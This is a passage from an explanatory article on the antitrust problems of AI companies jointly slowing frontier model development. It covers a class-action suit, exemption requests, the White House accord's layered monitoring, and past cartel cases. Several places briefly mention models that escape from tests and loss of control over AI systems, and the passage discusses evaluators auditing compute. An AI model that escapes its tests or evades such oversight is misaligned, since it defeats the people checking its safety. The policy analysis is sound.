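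Anthropic's six-week delay could help either side. The plaintiffs can say that Anthropic was carrying out the agreement. Anthropic can answer that it acted alone, although Amodei also encouraged other companies to follow its example. Subscribers would still have to show what they had lost, which is hard because nobody has trained the model they went without.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work for safety, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or even an exemption. They object to competitors deciding together to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court told the engineers who had banned competitive bidding something similar.

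SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and take its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge has refused to separate the company from the others, Mathur-Ashton reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling does not address whether the companies agreed to anything.

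### The request for an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and wrote that the government could mediate between the companies or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. But according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had by 7 October approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

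Asking for a waiver to hold conversations is very different from asking for an exemption to slow down. Engineers from two companies could use the waiver to compare how their models escaped from tests, without either company delaying anything. The exemption would let the companies agree to keep better products from their customers.

Officials in the Trump administration were sceptical to different degrees. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption and new regulations together, because the combination could shut out challengers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern and said the administration was considering new guidance. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports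 that no lab had asked for a meeting by 17 September.

Two leading antitrust officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". His point applies better to the narrow request than to the broad one. Kanter also said that the companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, which supporters of a joint slowdown deny.

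In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers on whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. The Chamber lobbies for American business, and its members include companies that sell AI and many more that buy it. It says it chose experts from across the political spectrum. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One wanted regulation in advance instead, and at least one was open to an exemption. Another warned against letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because other social goals would soon follow. The summary gives the range of views but not how many experts held each.

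President Trump had rejected the call for a slowdown, but on 29 September he presented a voluntary agreement on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards.

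That gives the companies a politically safe reason to talk, but not immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that government officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that informal approval was no defence, because Congress had set a procedure for granting immunity and the companies hadn't followed it.

### Who can commit a company to a slowdown?

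A chief executive can usually delay the company's own training run, as Amodei did. Promising competitors to delay one is a more serious step, and some of those who replied to him may have lacked the authority to do so. Hassabis, for example, runs one division of Google, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House accord.

Boards of directors have more authority, because American courts generally leave them free to make business decisions, including postponing a profitable product for safety. Anthropic's directors have extra latitude because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. But no board can authorise its company to break competition law, however good its reasons.

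A shareholder vote could show that the owners accept the cost of waiting, but it would do little to reassure customers, because shareholders may profit if competition weakens. Many pension and index funds own shares in several AI companies, so they could gain from a joint slowdown even if one of those companies fell behind. A vote at Meta would mean even less, since Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

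Staff can't commit the company either, but the board could learn from a confidential ballot whether the people who build the models think the extra time would be useful. Staff would also be among the first to notice if managers secretly kept training models.

All of these people can agree only on behalf of the company, not for subscribers, competitors or the people whom a dangerous model might harm, so a joint slowdown also needs authority from a government. How much it needs depends on which route the companies take.

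### Slowing down alone, or through shared standards

A company that slows down alone needs nobody's permission, and even the plaintiffs in the lawsuit don't object to it. If the company publishes its reasons and its evaluators' findings, competitors can decide separately whether to do the same. Setting conditions is riskier, because a chief executive who announces "We will pause if our three main rivals do" comes close to making them an offer, and a court could treat their replies as acceptance.

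Joint safety standards also carry fairly little antitrust risk if they stay technical. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could normally share information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software. AI companies could probably share incident reports and details of how models escape on similar terms. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for companies that do research together, but it doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the joint project. It would cover four companies building a better test for escaping models, but not an agreement among them to postpone their own models.

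A European case shows how such talks can go wrong. From 2009 to 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss how to clean diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a fluid called AdBlue, which removes harmful nitrogen oxides. The carmakers agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how much fluid a car would use on average. They also assured one another that none of them would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

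In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to restrict technical development. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers hadn't fixed prices, and the Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

The carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, while AI companies would hold back one that might endanger it. Defenders of pacing can point to this as a real moral difference, but AI companies could still repeat the carmakers' mistake. If they agree that two weeks of testing is enough for any new model, a company that had planned six weeks could stop after two, knowing that no competitor will embarrass it by testing for longer. A joint standard should therefore be a minimum, and no company should promise the others not to exceed it. The Commission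 did accept some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add AdBlue.

### Getting permission from the government

Companies that want to coordinate more closely can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to sue. In 2020 the department told Eli Lilly and several other drug companies that it wouldn't challenge their plan to share information about factories and supplies for Covid-19 antibody treatments. The companies had promised not to exchange information on prices.

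The drug companies wanted to supply more medicine sooner. A slowdown would reduce and delay the supply of AI, so AI companies could expect a much less favourable reply. Even a favourable letter wouldn't stop subscribers or state governments from suing, though courts might find it persuasive. Nor would it give the companies a public mandate, because it would state only whether one department intends to take them to court.

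The Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 for mobilising industry, offers more protection. Section 708 allows competitors to make voluntary agreements under government supervision:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. Officials call the companies together, chair their meetings and keep a full transcript. The Justice Department and the FTC take part.
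3. The attorney general finds in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
4. Companies that follow the agreement can use it as a defence in antitrust cases. It lapses after five years unless the government renews it.

The government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could argue that it covers AI agents that attack hospitals or power grids. But they have mostly used it to increase supplies, and a court might doubt that it permits an agreement to reduce them. The procedure also has to start with the president, and Trump opposes a slowdown.

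A statute could settle the matter, but the narrow antitrust exemption proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would not protect a joint decision to delay models. It would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. According to Asianet Newsable, the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill by September.

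Alternatively, Congress could require every frontier developer to wait or to meet a safety standard, as Amodei now proposes. Felstead thinks this would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. The law would also bind companies that never agreed to slow down, so the leaders wouldn't need promises from one another. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough, since a single company that breaks them could endanger the public.

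Passing a statute is the slowest route. Large companies can lobby to shape it, but so can smaller developers, unions and people who want AI banned, and voters can remove the legislators who pass it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and several of their leaders have called for AI regulation, but Trump could still veto a bill.

### Conditions for a joint slowdown

Until Congress acts, companies might persuade officials to supervise a limited joint slowdown. For example, four companies might want to wait 60 days before using their newest models to build the next ones.

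Because all four companies could profit from waiting, a public body should decide whether the wait is necessary and when it begins. Officials should attend the companies' discussions and publish a record, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. They should also stop the companies from discussing prices, customers or release dates.

Evaluators also have to check that all four companies are waiting. The public body should appoint them and the companies should share the cost, because evaluators whom a company chooses and pays have a reason to keep it happy. They would need to see records of how each company uses its computing power, because a secret training run looks much like any other large job. They should also report how much of the 60 days each company spent on safety research, since customers gain nothing from the wait if a company uses it to prepare its next commercial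 release.

Other developers need to be able to join on the same terms, and the leaders shouldn't decide who qualifies. A company whose models are far less capable should be free to keep training, even if it catches up a little. Before the slowdown begins, the public body should hear from smaller companies, open developers and customers, since they have the most to lose if the leaders are using safety as an excuse.

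The wait should end automatically after 60 days. Five years, the term under the Defense Production Act, would be far too long in an industry that releases new models every few months. If the evaluators find that a model still escapes from its tests, the public body could extend the wait for that model and explain why. The companies shouldn't be able to extend it by agreement, because they may come to like waiting together as it goes on.
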